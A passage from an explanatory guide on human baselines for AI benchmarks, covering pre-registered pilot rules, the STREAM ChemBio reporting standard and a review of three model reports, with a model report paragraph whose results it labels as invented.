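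Repeated significance tests cause a similar problem. If people and a model are equally good and researchers test for a difference after each of five equal batches, stopping at the first significant result, they will find a false difference about 14% of the time, instead of 5% with a single test. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, cited by Brysbaert, found that more freedom in the analysis can raise the error rate above 30%.

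A rule written before the pilot avoids this. For the 15-item example, it might have three parts:

- If two people misread an item, the developers reword it and test it on new people. Answers to the old wording do not count towards the human score.
- If fewer than 12 of the 15 volunteers finish within half an hour, the developers shorten the session and run another pilot.
- Otherwise they recruit 160 people for the main study, whether or not people did better than the models in the pilot.

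The developers should also decide beforehand whether to combine the pilot's answers with those from the main study, and which participants they will exclude.

### What a report should contain

*STREAM (ChemBio)* has three requirements for human baselines. A report should describe the participants and how the researchers recruited them, give the human results and any differences between the human and AI tests, and explain how the researchers got people to perform well. If there is no human baseline, the report should explain why and offer another comparison. The standard covers the quality of the reporting, not the study, so a weak baseline can meet it if the description is complete.

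Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to the reports that accompanied OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out in spring 2025, before the standard did. For 16 of the 23 criteria, they found at least one test that met the criterion at least partly. No report met the other seven, which include giving an example question and stating what evidence would disprove the conclusions.

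Unlike the other two reports, the Gemini report gave no human scores for a test of practical virology knowledge, but it was the only one to label confidence intervals for that test. Reed and colleagues added published expert scores to the Gemini results and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three.

Differences in the test can distort a comparison between experts and a model. On the virology test, the experts had to select every correct option, while Gemini had to pick only one. This can make a large difference to the score. OpenAI's o3 scored 59% on an early version of the test when it had to pick one option, and 44% on the final version when it had to select every correct one.

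For a small pilot, these requirements and the problems described above suggest that a report should include:

- the purpose of the pilot and the decision that depended on it;
- the reference population, the method of recruitment, and the number of people who received an invitation, started, finished and remained after exclusions;
- how the researchers chose the items, with one example and its answer;
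- the number of answers per item, the exposure limit and the order of the items;
- the instructions, time limit, tools, pay and feedback, with any differences from the models' test;
- the scoring rule and the number of right answers for every item;
- the intervals, and whether they allow for variation between people, between items or both;
- any faults, and which answers came before the corrections;
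- the rule for enlarging the study.

Most of this takes little space. With 15 items and 45 answers, the complete results fit into two sentences.

### A model paragraph

A report on the 15-item pilot, with invented results, could read as follows:

> This pilot checked whether the items and instructions were clear. Of 19 graduate students invited by email from one university, 15 took part and all finished. The test had three formats, each with one item at each of five difficulty levels. A program drew the items at random from 200 puzzles per level. Each student answered one item per format, so each item received three answers. Students and models had the same written instructions. Students could use pen and paper and had ten minutes per item, while the models had no time limit. From level 1 to level 5, the number of students who solved the item was 3, 3, 2, 2 and 1 in format A; 3, 2, 2, 1 and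 1 in format B; and 2, 3, 1, 1 and 0 in format C. The totals are 11, 9 and 7 out of 15, with 95% Wilson intervals of 48% to 89%, 36% to 80% and 25% to 70%. These intervals apply to similar students answering the same items and do not allow for variation between items. Two students misread a rule in item B4, which the developers have since reworded. The results do not show how hard each level is or whether any model performs as well as people.

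The paragraph leaves out the average of all 45 answers, which is 60%. Readers could easily mistake that figure for a human score on the whole benchmark, although it depends on 15 particular items and on the developers' choice to give every level equal weight.

A larger sample also needs a clear statement of its limits. Lin calls the 30 adults in the StateSight study a "convenience sample" and says that the aim was not "estimating population-level ability". The paper also describes the test conditions, so readers can judge the scores. Participants could zoom in on the images but could not use calculators, AI, internet search, scratch drawings or help from others. A later paper that cited their 80.8% on the cube questions simply as "human performance" would be making a claim that Lin avoided.
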